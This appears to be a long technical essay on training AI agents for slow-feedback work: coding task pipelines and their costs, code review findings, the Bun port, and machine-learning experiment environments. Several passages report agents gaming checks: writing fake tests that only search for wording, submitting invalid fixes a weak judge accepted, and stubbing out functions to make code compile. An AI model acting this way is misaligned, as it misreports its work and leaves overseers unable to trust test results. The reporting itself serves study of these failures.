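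Mid-training needs examples, and some kinds of work provide better ones than others. Cotra noted in 2022 that most of the reasoning behind a program shows up in its code, while a biology paper leaves out some of the thinking and experimentation. When a task has few recorded examples and no shorter version to practise on, the low pass rate remains a serious obstacle.

### Whether longer tasks need more episodes

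The calculations so far count only the information in the score, but an agent also sees what happens after each of its actions. Patel makes the same point about entrepreneurs, who learn much more from a failed company than the one bit that it failed.

Learning theorists have studied how the number of episodes an agent needs depends on their length in a simplified setting. The agent faces a limited number of situations, with a limited number of actions in each, and can return to the same situation many times. The total reward for an episode is at most 1, regardless of its length. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal strategy must grow as some power of their length. Ruosong Wang and colleagues disproved this in 2020 with a method for which the number grows only logarithmically, so episodes a hundred times longer might require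 a few times as many attempts. A year later Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du found an efficient algorithm that needs hardly more episodes than if each one contained a single decision. Roughly speaking, the agent goes through more situations in a longer episode and so learns more about the effects of its actions.

These results are the best theoretical case against the premise that a long episode teaches no more than a short one, but they don't transfer easily to software or research. The number of episodes needed grows with the number of possible situations, and a software project rarely returns to exactly the same one. The algorithms also track what each action led to, while the group comparison that developers commonly use on language models is based only on the final score.

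*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reports that, for methods that estimate directly how to change the weights, longer tasks need proportionally more samples because the estimate gets noisier. Later events can easily obscure the effect of a single early decision. If a good decision raises the chance of final success from 40% to 60%, it takes roughly 100 attempts with each option to tell which is better. If later events dilute the effect to an increase from 49% to 51%, it takes about 10,000.

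Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie proved in 2025 that learning from an outcome reward is harder than learning from process rewards by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. Waiting until the end for a reward therefore doesn't make learning exponentially harder, but a power can still be large. For example, 1,000 squared is a million. The result holds only if the available attempts cover the situations that a good strategy would lead to, which is similar to Millidge's condition that the starting model must already succeed some of the time.

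All of these theorems measure difficulty in episodes. If an agent needed 10,000 episodes to learn a one-hour task and the same number to learn a one-day task, the two tasks would count as equally hard by this measure, even though the one-day task would take 24 times as many hours.

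## Simulators for digital work

Developers can make up for some of the slowness of long episodes by running many at once. They can copy a coding agent's whole working environment, which they can't do with a robot arm. The copy is also more faithful than a robot simulator, which only approximates friction and contact, because it runs the same code as the original. If a calendar app crashes on 29 February, the copy crashes at the same line of code, so a fix that works in the copy should work in the original.

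### Turning a repository into a practice task

Most practice tasks for coding agents come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A project's *repository* contains its files and all their earlier saved versions, called *commits*. When a user reports a bug, a programmer can propose a fix in a *pull request*, a set of changes for the project's owners to accept or reject. Many pull requests add tests that check the fix.

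Suppose a pull request repairs the calendar app and adds two tests for 29 February. To make a task from it, developers separate the fix from the tests and go back to the commit just before the fix. They build a *container*, an isolated package with the code, the right version of the programming language and every add-on library the app needs. Then they run the new tests before and after applying the fix. The tests should fail before and pass after, which confirms that they detect the bug and that a solution exists.

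Next, the developers hide the solution. They keep the new tests out of the agent's copy and, as the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes, delete the project's history, where an agent could find the real fix. They save the container as an *image*, a file from which a computer can start any number of identical copies. Each agent gets the bug report and its own copy. When it submits its changes, a program runs the hidden tests, along with older tests that check whether the agent broke anything else, and gives a score of 1 or 0. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this grading in a separate environment, so the agent can't tamper with it.

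To reset the task, the developers delete the copy and start another. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 copies at once. One large project allowed each copy four processor cores and up to 24 gigabytes of memory. At that allowance, 10,000 copies would need 40,000 cores and up to 240 terabytes of memory.

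### How much of the work is automatic

The hardest step is installing the right software. Old code may need library versions that conflict with each other or that nobody distributes any more. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, set up 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories largely by hand, which took about 200 person-hours. The resulting software images filled 6 terabytes.

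Four months later, in *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order. They built one working container per repository, then broke the code inside it. A language model rewrote functions badly, or a script made mechanical changes such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator. Each change that made at least one existing test fail became a task. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than 3 cents each, with about 20 hours of human work.

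In 2026, several teams automated the installation too. An agent reads the project's instructions, tries to install everything, looks at the error messages and tries again. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a system on 64 machines for two weeks. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 20 programming languages. Alibaba's Qwen team made the largest collection, with more than 800,000 tasks, in *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

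| Collection | Source | Tasks | Repositories | Candidates that became tasks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Pan and colleagues | 2,438 | 11 | – | 200 hours of human work |
| SWE-smith | Yang and colleagues | 50,137 | 128 | 50% | $1,360 and 20 hours of human work |
| OpenSWE | Fu and colleagues | 45,320 | 12,800 | 8% | $891,000 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Badertdinov and colleagues | 32,079 | 3,617 | 5% | $1,900 for the installing agent, plus 26,400 hours of machine time |
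| SWE-Universe | Chen and colleagues | 807,693 | 52,960 | 76% | – |

The shares aren't directly comparable, because each team counted from a different point. Chen and colleagues began with 33 million pull requests and filtered them down to about a million before building anything. A share can also be low because the agent had few tries. Badertdinov and colleagues gave their agent one try per repository, and it succeeded on about a fifth of them. On a test set of 103 repositories, one version of the agent succeeded 27% of the time with one try and 63% with ten.

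Company reports describe similar pipelines. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* reports more than 100,000 environments, after improvements raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

Some tasks run but are still flawed. Fu and colleagues found bug reports that gave away the answer and pull requests that didn't fix the intended bug. The agents that build tasks also take shortcuts, and some wrote "tests" that only searched the code for the expected wording without running it. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 built a working test for 85% of pull requests, or 78% after the team excluded these fakes. Their own pipeline rejects such tests automatically, but they acknowledge that some finished tasks still have vague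 descriptions or tests that don't match the descriptions.

Even so, the scores are good enough to train on. Chen and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning on a fairly small model, and its success rate rose from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of bug fixes in several programming languages.

Artificial bugs can be nearly as useful as real ones. Yang and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on solutions to a different kind of bug, and tested the copies on real bugs. The copy trained on reversed pull requests solved 9.2%, against 8.6% for the one trained on mechanical changes, a difference well within the margin of error. The copy trained on bugs that a model had inserted on request did worse, at 5.7%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model trained on SWE-smith's tasks did slightly worse than one trained on the far smaller SWE-Gym set. The paper attributes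 this to real tasks being better than artificial ones, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

Most of these tasks are small. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, far less work than a project that lasts for days. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a pipeline that creates longer tasks. The agent gets a written specification and an empty workspace and has to rebuild an entire program, which is then checked with the original project's tests. The pipeline has produced 10,159 such tasks, and the median original program has about 4,200 lines in 26 files.

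Slow feedback affects the design of these tasks as well. The usual way to find out whether a task is worth training on is to let a model attempt it, which is expensive when the attempt means writing a whole program. RepoFactory therefore scores each task without running a model on it:

task score = validity × coupling × scope

Validity is 1 if the original program passes the tests and the empty workspace fails them, and 0 otherwise. Coupling is the share of function pairs in which one function can reach the other through a chain of calls. Scope grows with the number of lines of code and outside libraries. An agent revises the task for up to 12 rounds to raise the score.

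Training on these tasks raised a model's score on a benchmark for writing whole programs from 23.8% to 46.4%. Without the revision rounds, the model reached 41.3%, so the easily computed score seems to be a useful substitute for real attempts. The experiment shows that developers can build long tasks automatically, but it didn't test how well trial and error works on them, because the model learned by imitating a stronger model's better attempts.

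### What one task costs

After developers have built a task, they pay for computation every time a model attempts it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this expense. They assumed that an attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens, that a million tokens cost $15, and that a model makes 64 attempts at each task so that the algorithm can compare them:

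500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

Companies use a task in several training runs, and over five runs the computation for that task comes to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100, and they predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, builds and sells such tasks, so it would benefit if customers agreed.

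The estimate also depends on rough inputs. When Erdil and colleagues wrote, typical attempts in advanced training used about 100,000 tokens, a fifth of the assumed number. The $15 is what xAI charged customers in August 2025 for text written by its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues use this price because a company could sell the computation it uses for training. But much of an agent's record is files and test results that it only reads, and companies usually charge less for those.

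For an Epoch AI post, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. Several agreed that most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, and that $20,000 is possible but rare. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. These prices are mostly lower than Erdil and colleagues predicted, but similar to the cost of the computation that a task uses.

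Longer episodes change this balance. An agent that works for days might use 10 million tokens per attempt. With the same price and number of attempts, the costs are:

| Tokens per attempt | One attempt | One training run (64 attempts) | Five training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 10 million | $150 | $9,600 | $48,000 |

At 10 million tokens, a $2,000 task costs about 4% as much as the computation spent on it. A single training run on 10,000 such tasks would cost $96 million, compared with $4.8 million at 500,000 tokens. Both runs would produce the same number of scores, so each score would cost twenty times as much in the longer run. The largest companies could afford this. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

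Developers can't easily save money by making fewer attempts. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time on a new task. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success, which the comparison requires. With 16 attempts, the chance falls to about 28%.

The interviewees said the hardest part of producing more good tasks was managing the people who write them and checking their work. The most important requirement is that a high score means the model really solved the task, which takes many rounds of correction to achieve. The automatic pipelines avoid much of this labour for bug fixes, because the original programmers already wrote the tests.

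### Where exact copies end

These collections leave out software that is hard to copy. RepoFactory skips projects that need outside services, internet access, a graphical interface or special hardware. Badertdinov and colleagues include only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes systems made of several connected services and databases. The collections' success rates therefore apply to the part of software work that is easiest to simulate.

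These simulators leave out *stored state*, the data that a running system has built up. An online shop's database might contain ten years of orders, including strange entries that cause half of its bugs. Copying that database into a simulator would expose customers' private information, and filling the simulator with invented orders would probably leave out the strange entries.

*Production traffic*, the requests that real users send to a live system, is also hard to simulate. Developers can record a day of requests and replay them to test a change. But if an agent's change makes the checkout page slower, real shoppers may give up, while the replay will still include their purchases. Colleagues are just as hard to simulate. Kourabi and Patel describe practice environments in which a message arrives halfway through the work and asks the agent for a different feature. This is good practice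 for handling interruptions, but somebody has to decide in advance what the simulated colleague wants.

Companies have spent the most on substitutes for live websites. Amazon has blocked agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Start-ups therefore build imitations of popular sites and sell them to AI companies. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to several million dollars. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good imitation of a complicated product, such as the messaging program Slack, can cost around $300,000. One imitation can support hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 site with 200 tasks costs $100 per task, and the buyer can reuse it for later models.

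Cloned sites bring back something like the sim-to-real gap. Their builders can't see the original site's code, so they write their own and try to match the site's behaviour. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many clones are too buggy to be useful. An agent trained on a buggy clone may learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have. Google has an advantage because it owns widely used programs such as Docs and Sheets and doesn't need to imitate them.

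Dwarkesh Patel expects clones to become much cheaper to build once AI can write accurate ones, and he points out that rebuilding whole applications would also be good programming practice. RepoFactory already uses rebuilding as practice, though only for programs without a graphical interface. Cheaper clones would help with shopping and office work, but they wouldn't show how customers respond to a new product.

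### Models that predict what the computer would do

Some roboticists use learned world models in place of hand-written physics. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to bug fixing. An ordinary sandbox still handles opening and editing files, which takes little compute and has to be exact. When the agent runs the program, a language model predicts the output, including any error messages. When the agent submits its fix, a second model generates a predicted test report and a pass-or-fail result.

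The team trained both models on recordings of agents working in real containers. Both are also given the correct fix, which stays hidden from the agent. The main benefit is not having to install each project's software, which let the team use 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories, including projects that might never have run in a container.

Sun and colleagues gave the same agent either real or predicted feedback while it worked, then ran the real tests on its fixes. The agent solved 68.4% of the problems with real feedback and 60.2% with the best predictions. The best judging model agreed with the real tests on 77% of attempts. Of the fixes it passed, 22% failed the real tests.

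These predictions worked well for collecting examples to imitate. A model trained on 5,700 attempts made with predicted feedback solved 52.2% of the problems, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number of attempts made in real containers. In the main experiment, imitation raised a model's score from 6.2% to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning with predicted feedback, the part of training that depends most on accurate scores, added only three more points, bringing it to 55.0%.

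Trial and error can also go wrong when the judge is weak. In one run, Sun and colleagues used a judging model that gave its verdict without first reasoning through the tests. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter because it had learned to submit quick, invalid fixes that the judge accepted. Training stayed stable when the judge reasoned first.

SWE-World saves installation and storage, but the experiment doesn't show that predictions can speed up slow feedback, since the real tests would have taken little time anyway. A learned simulator would shorten an episode only if it replaced a slow event, such as a customer's reply that takes two days. To learn to predict such replies, the simulator would need records of many real ones. Companies have plenty of old emails, but those show how customers answered the messages they received, and an agent may write something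 quite different.

Patel has suggested going further, with what he calls *dreaming*. After working in a company for a while, a model would write its own practice version of the situation, rehearse different strategies in it thousands of times, and update its weights based on what worked. He compares this to EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of simulated moves for every move in the real game. It would probably beat a human beginner after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours.

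If dreaming worked, a model could get thousands of scored attempts from one slow experience. Patel calls the idea much more speculative than his other proposals, because the world is far harder to simulate than a board game. The results from SWE-World suggest how hard it might be, since its predictors often made mistakes about ordinary programs even though they had seen the correct fix and had trained on thousands of recordings. A model that had spent a week in an unfamiliar company would have much less information, and errors in how it simulated customers might not show up until it tried its new strategy on real ones.

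## Software projects that last for days

Even when tests run in seconds, a program can pass all of them and still be bad software.

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic asks an agent for an app that lets patients book appointments. The agent works for two days and all its tests pass. In the first week, staff realise they wanted patients to pay a deposit, which they never told the agent. In January, a rush of bookings makes the app freeze. In spring, somebody discovers that changing a number in the web address brings up another patient's record. A year later the clinic opens a second branch, and a programmer finds that the code assumes in forty places that there is only one branch, and is too tangled to change safely.

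The agent made all of these mistakes during the same two days, but feedback on them takes between a week and a year to arrive. How much this slows training depends on how often code that passes its tests turns out to be bad and whether developers can find the problems sooner.

### What reviewers find in code that passes

Some of these problems show up as soon as an experienced programmer reads the code. In large open-source projects, *maintainers* decide whether to merge each proposed change into the official version. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two such projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their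 own, three had poor documentation, and one still didn't work correctly. The reviewers estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time people had needed for the whole task.

Four submissions are a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from the history of 12 Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. Because reviewers disagree, METR measured the models against this 68% instead of 100%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers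 would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Many of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In other cases the code broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed functional faults too. The human solutions to these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, and a project that lasts for days leaves much more room for such faults.

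METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which a human contributor would normally have, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

More recent models still struggle on benchmarks that grade code on quality as well as correctness. Snorkel AI (2026) runs Senior SWE-bench, which counts a task as solved only if the code is correct and "tasteful" by the standards of a senior engineer. In July 2026, the three leading models each solved 33 tasks, with only 13 in common. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* later listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 39.3%. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that fails code for any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. On the 50 hardest tasks,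 the best model scored 13.4%. Both companies sell AI products. Their tasks are also harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the quality requirements.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

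In 35.5% of them, the tests required a detail the task description never mentioned. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that names it differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

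The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a model had often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, even though three experts reviewed each one before it entered the set.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found that 200 of the 731 tasks were broken. Engineers working separately, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

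By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these are too easy because the tests check only part of the requested feature, which the engineers thought was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also remember the answers. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting it knew from the project's later release notes.

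If the tests used in training reject every correct solution, the model learns nothing and the only harm is wasted computation. But tests that are too lenient reward incomplete solutions, so the model learns to write more of them.

### Agents that build on their own code

Reviewers can guess whether code will be hard to change later, but testing this requires changing the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then extend it two to seven times as new requirements arrived. The agents couldn't see the tests or later requirements. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. The next round adds two more programming languages, and the fifth round adds another three. An agent that designed its first version around Python has to redo much of it twice.

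The benchmark has 36 such problems, with 196 rounds in total. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of rounds. This measure is harsh because each round repeats earlier tests, so one early mistake can count several times. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of rounds and the tests of the main features in 66.8%. Averaged over the models, the pass rate for main features fell from 64.6% in the first round to 35.5% in the last, although the later requirements may have been harder.

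Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. Code tends to become hard to modify when programmers keep adding special cases to the same few functions. To detect this, they gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

*Erosion* is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and five functions with 4 paths and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. The agents' programs averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the GitHub projects. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

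Agents told to avoid sloppy code wrote cleaner code at first, but in most cases it still got worse from round to round, and the agents passed slightly fewer rounds. Newer models have improved unevenly. According to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes every test in 16.3% of rounds, barely more than GPT-5.5. Of the lines it writes, 16% are redundant or duplicated, which is half of GPT-5.5's share and below the 19% average for the GitHub projects. However, its erosion is slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

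Erosion matters less if agents can work with code that people find unreadable. METR raises this possibility but thinks it somewhat unlikely, because well-organised code generally becomes more useful as a project grows.

### A port with the answers already available

Given all this, one of the largest projects that AI agents have completed seems surprising. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The code was for Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and their mistakes caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. Sumner's account isn't independent, because he created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

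The agents could look up almost everything they needed to know. If they were unsure how a feature should behave, they could read the old code. Bun's tests, which make more than a million individual checks, are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions.

Feedback therefore arrived throughout the 11 days. At the busiest times about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two other copies reviewed each change. The *compiler*, which turns code into a program the computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of things to fix. In the first full test run, 972 test files had failures. Two days later only 23 did, and eventually every test passed on all six types of computer. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

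He also had to watch the agents. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, and he had to change their instructions to stop it.

The port passed more than a million checks but still had mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known *regressions*, things that worked before and no longer did. In one, a necessary command sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the code worked in testing but failed for users. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. Security reviews found more problems, as did *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds in huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing ran parts of Bun 100 billion times and led to about 15 more fixes.

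For a program of this size, 19 regressions is still a good result, and the team has fixed all of them. Anthropic's coding tool has used the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the tool. A program that passes tests this thorough is close to being good software. But Bun was five years old by then, and many of its tests presumably exist because a user once reported a bug, so the agents' fast feedback depended partly on earlier, slower feedback from users.

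Training on such a project would still be expensive. At $165,000 per attempt, a group of 64 would cost about $10.6 million, and the final scores would arrive after 11 days.

### A product with no specification

The agent that builds the clinic's app has no old version to consult. It can write its own tests, but they only check the program against the agent's interpretation of the request. If the agent assumed that patients don't pay deposits, its tests will confirm that the app doesn't charge one.

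| Question | Bun port | Booking app |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do what people want? | Compare it with the old program | Let staff and patients use it |
| Does it cope with real use? | Run existing projects on it | Guess how patients will behave, or wait for them |
| Is it secure? | Reviews and fuzzing find some holes | Reviews and fuzzing find some holes |
| Is it easy to change? | Mostly known, because the structure is the same as before | Wait for the next requirements |

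Most multi-day projects are probably more like the app than the port, though nobody seems to have counted them directly. To compare test scores with human review, METR had to pick tasks whose original programmers had written good tests, and it notes that a lot of code has few. It also chose projects that hold all their discussions in public. In a company, much of what a programmer needs to know comes up in meetings and private messages. OpenAI points out that even in open-source projects, a change often follows a long exchange between maintainers and contributors, and the written description leaves some of it out.

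Complete ports have also been rare. Sumner writes that rewriting a program has historically been a terrible idea, and that without AI a rewrite would have stopped all other work on Bun for a year. His team would have kept fixing the bugs one by one instead. Agents may make ports more common by reducing the work they take, and the typical project would then be easier to check. Much other work falls between the two cases. When a team adds a feature to an existing product, the old tests show whether anything else broke, but nobody has written tests for the new feature yet.

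### Turning late defects into early tests

One reply is that developers have to wait only once to discover each problem. After the clinic's records leak, a programmer can write a test that changes the number in the web address and checks that the app refuses access. Every agent that later practises on a similar app can get this feedback within seconds. Bun's team has partly automated this process. The fuzzer sends each bug it finds to Claude, which writes a fix and a way to reproduce the bug.

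Old projects contain years of such discoveries. Developers could take a program as it was in 2020, have an agent add a feature, and then run the tests that programmers wrote for that feature over the following five years. Within a few minutes, the agent would get feedback that took the programmers five years to accumulate.

But those tests were responses to mistakes people made in the code, and an agent makes different mistakes. Most of Bun's 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and nobody had a reason to test for those differences while Bun was written in Zig. Old tests may also depend on the original design, like the ones that load `get_annotation`, so an agent that finds a better design may fail them.

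Orlanski and colleagues object that replaying a project's history can't teach an agent about its own design decisions when each task starts from code that people wrote. In their benchmark, the agent has to build on its own earlier code. GPT-5.5 took about six minutes per round and got through an average problem in roughly half an hour, whereas a real team might receive the same requirements over many months. Feedback on design is slow mainly because new requirements arrive slowly, and developers who write them in advance can deliver them as fast as the agent can work.

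Somebody still has to invent those requirements, and Orlanski and colleagues wrote all 36 problems by hand. Real requests also depend on what people think of the version they have. The clinic may ask for a telephone line next if patients find the app confusing, or for video appointments if they like it. A project's history contains only the requests that followed the version people built.

An agent may not need late feedback on every project if good habits carry over from one to the next. After thousands of practice problems in which rigid code makes new requirements harder to meet, it might learn not to write a clinic's location into forty places. It couldn't learn from other projects that this clinic wanted deposits, but it could ask.

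## Machine learning experiments

Nobody can say in advance whether a new way of training a model will work, so researchers have to train one to find out, whereas the clinic could have told the agent about deposits before it wrote any code. For example, researchers might filter the training text more strictly, then measure how well the model predicts text it hasn't met before. The result is a single number, and they can repeat the run from the same starting point. But each run occupies chips for minutes, days or months, and an agent that thinks faster still has to wait for it. These experiments are closer to practice on a real robot than any other work agents do on computers.

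### From five minutes to nine months

Karpathy's autoresearch is at one extreme, with runs that each take five minutes on a single chip. The fixed time makes results comparable even when the agent has changed the size of the model (techntrek, 2026). The agent can edit only one file and can't change the code that calculates the score.

At the other extreme are frontier training runs. Epoch AI finds that they have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. The limit is economic. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start gives the run more time, but commits the company to older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation for the same price, which multiplies to about 4.05.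 A run of L years then achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when L is 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of about 6 to 14 months.

Many experiments fall between these extremes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained small models for one to three days each on eight chips. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used about 820,000 chip-hours to compare training datasets by training 1,050 small models on them.

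| Experiment | Time | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autoresearch run | 5 minutes | 1 | 0.08 |
| One training run by Yang and colleagues | 1–3 days | 8 | 190–580 |
| All 1,050 models by Magnusson and colleagues | – | – | 820,000 |
| Frontier run, assuming 30,000 chips | 3 months | 30,000 | 65 million |

On these figures, one frontier run uses as much chip time as nearly 800 million five-minute runs, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed.

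### Why quick experiments crowd out good ones

Yang and colleagues wanted to use trial and error to teach an agent to do machine learning. They used tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. The agent writes a program that trains a model, a computer runs the program, and the competition score is the agent's reward.

Some of these programs finish in a second and others take hours. To avoid waiting for the slowest, developers can update the weights whenever results arrive, but this favours quick programs. Suppose one machine repeatedly runs a program that takes one minute and another runs one that takes ten. After an hour the algorithm has 60 results from the first and six from the second, so the quick program has influenced the weights ten times as often, even if the slow one is better. Very slow programs may hit a time limit and receive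 no reward.

In a competition to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed, the agent soon wrote only simple programs that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Yang and colleagues countered this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, so that a ten-minute result counted ten times as much as a one-minute result. The agent then tried slower and better methods, and the full system reached 0.66. The correction didn't fully remove the preference for fast programs, since average running times still fell during training.

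They also added process rewards. A program scored −10 if it failed completely and earned 0.1 for each stage it completed, such as loading the data. To track the stages, a separate copy of the model inserted commands that print a message after each one. If the agent had inserted the commands itself, it could have learned to print the messages without doing the work.

After training, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on nine of 12 competitions, counting one in which Claude produced no valid entry. The average improvement was 22%. However, the team trained a separate copy of the model for each competition, and the program that graded the final entries also supplied the training rewards. The experiment therefore shows that trial and error can find a good solution to one competition, but it didn't test whether an agent can learn to run experiments well in general.

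A later paper by Tian and Yang, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), describes a method that estimates how much reward the agent earns per unit of time. It then subtracts from each action's reward the amount the agent would usually earn in the time that action takes. If the agent usually earns 0.01 points a minute, a ten-minute program has to score at least 0.1 points more than an instant one to be worth running. The earlier method keeps slow experiments from losing merely because they are slow, and this one also requires their extra reward to make up for the extra time.

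### Practice on tiny datasets

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, traced most of the delay in machine learning experiments to the size of the datasets. The 60 Kaggle competitions they started from averaged about 4 million examples each, and running an agent's code took 196 seconds on average. An attempt with 20 such runs would take more than an hour.

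Cutting down the original datasets would have made the old test sets and human rankings meaningless, so the Meta team had language models invent new competitions with only 50 to 200 examples each. In one, the agent rates road damage from images. A hidden rule sets the correct rating from the share of pixels on an edge, and the generating program adds blur to make the rule harder to discover. The program also tries several standard methods on the data, and their scores become thresholds for partial rewards.

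This produced 848 practice tasks on which code ran in 14 seconds on average, about a thirteenth of the original time. Twenty runs took less than five minutes. Zhou and colleagues could therefore let every attempt finish and still train each version of the model on its own attempts.

The trained models were tested on 22 real competitions by counting how often each would have won a medal against the original human entrants.

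| Model size | Medals before training | Medals after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| 30 billion parameters | 3 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

Training doubled the largest model's medals, but that meant only three more. With AIDE, a different program for managing the agent's drafts and revisions, training made no difference to its medals. On a second benchmark of 62 competitions, training raised its score relative to human competitors from 29.1 to 38.6 with one such program and from 26.0 to 28.7 with AIDE. Practice on tiny datasets seems to help with real ones, though how much depends on the program managing the agent.

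It also leaves out part of the skill, because the training excluded any attempt in which code ran for more than 90 seconds, so the agent couldn't learn when a long experiment is worth running. Some methods, such as training a large neural network from scratch, usually need far more than 200 examples to do well, so an agent that practises only on tiny datasets might learn to avoid these methods.

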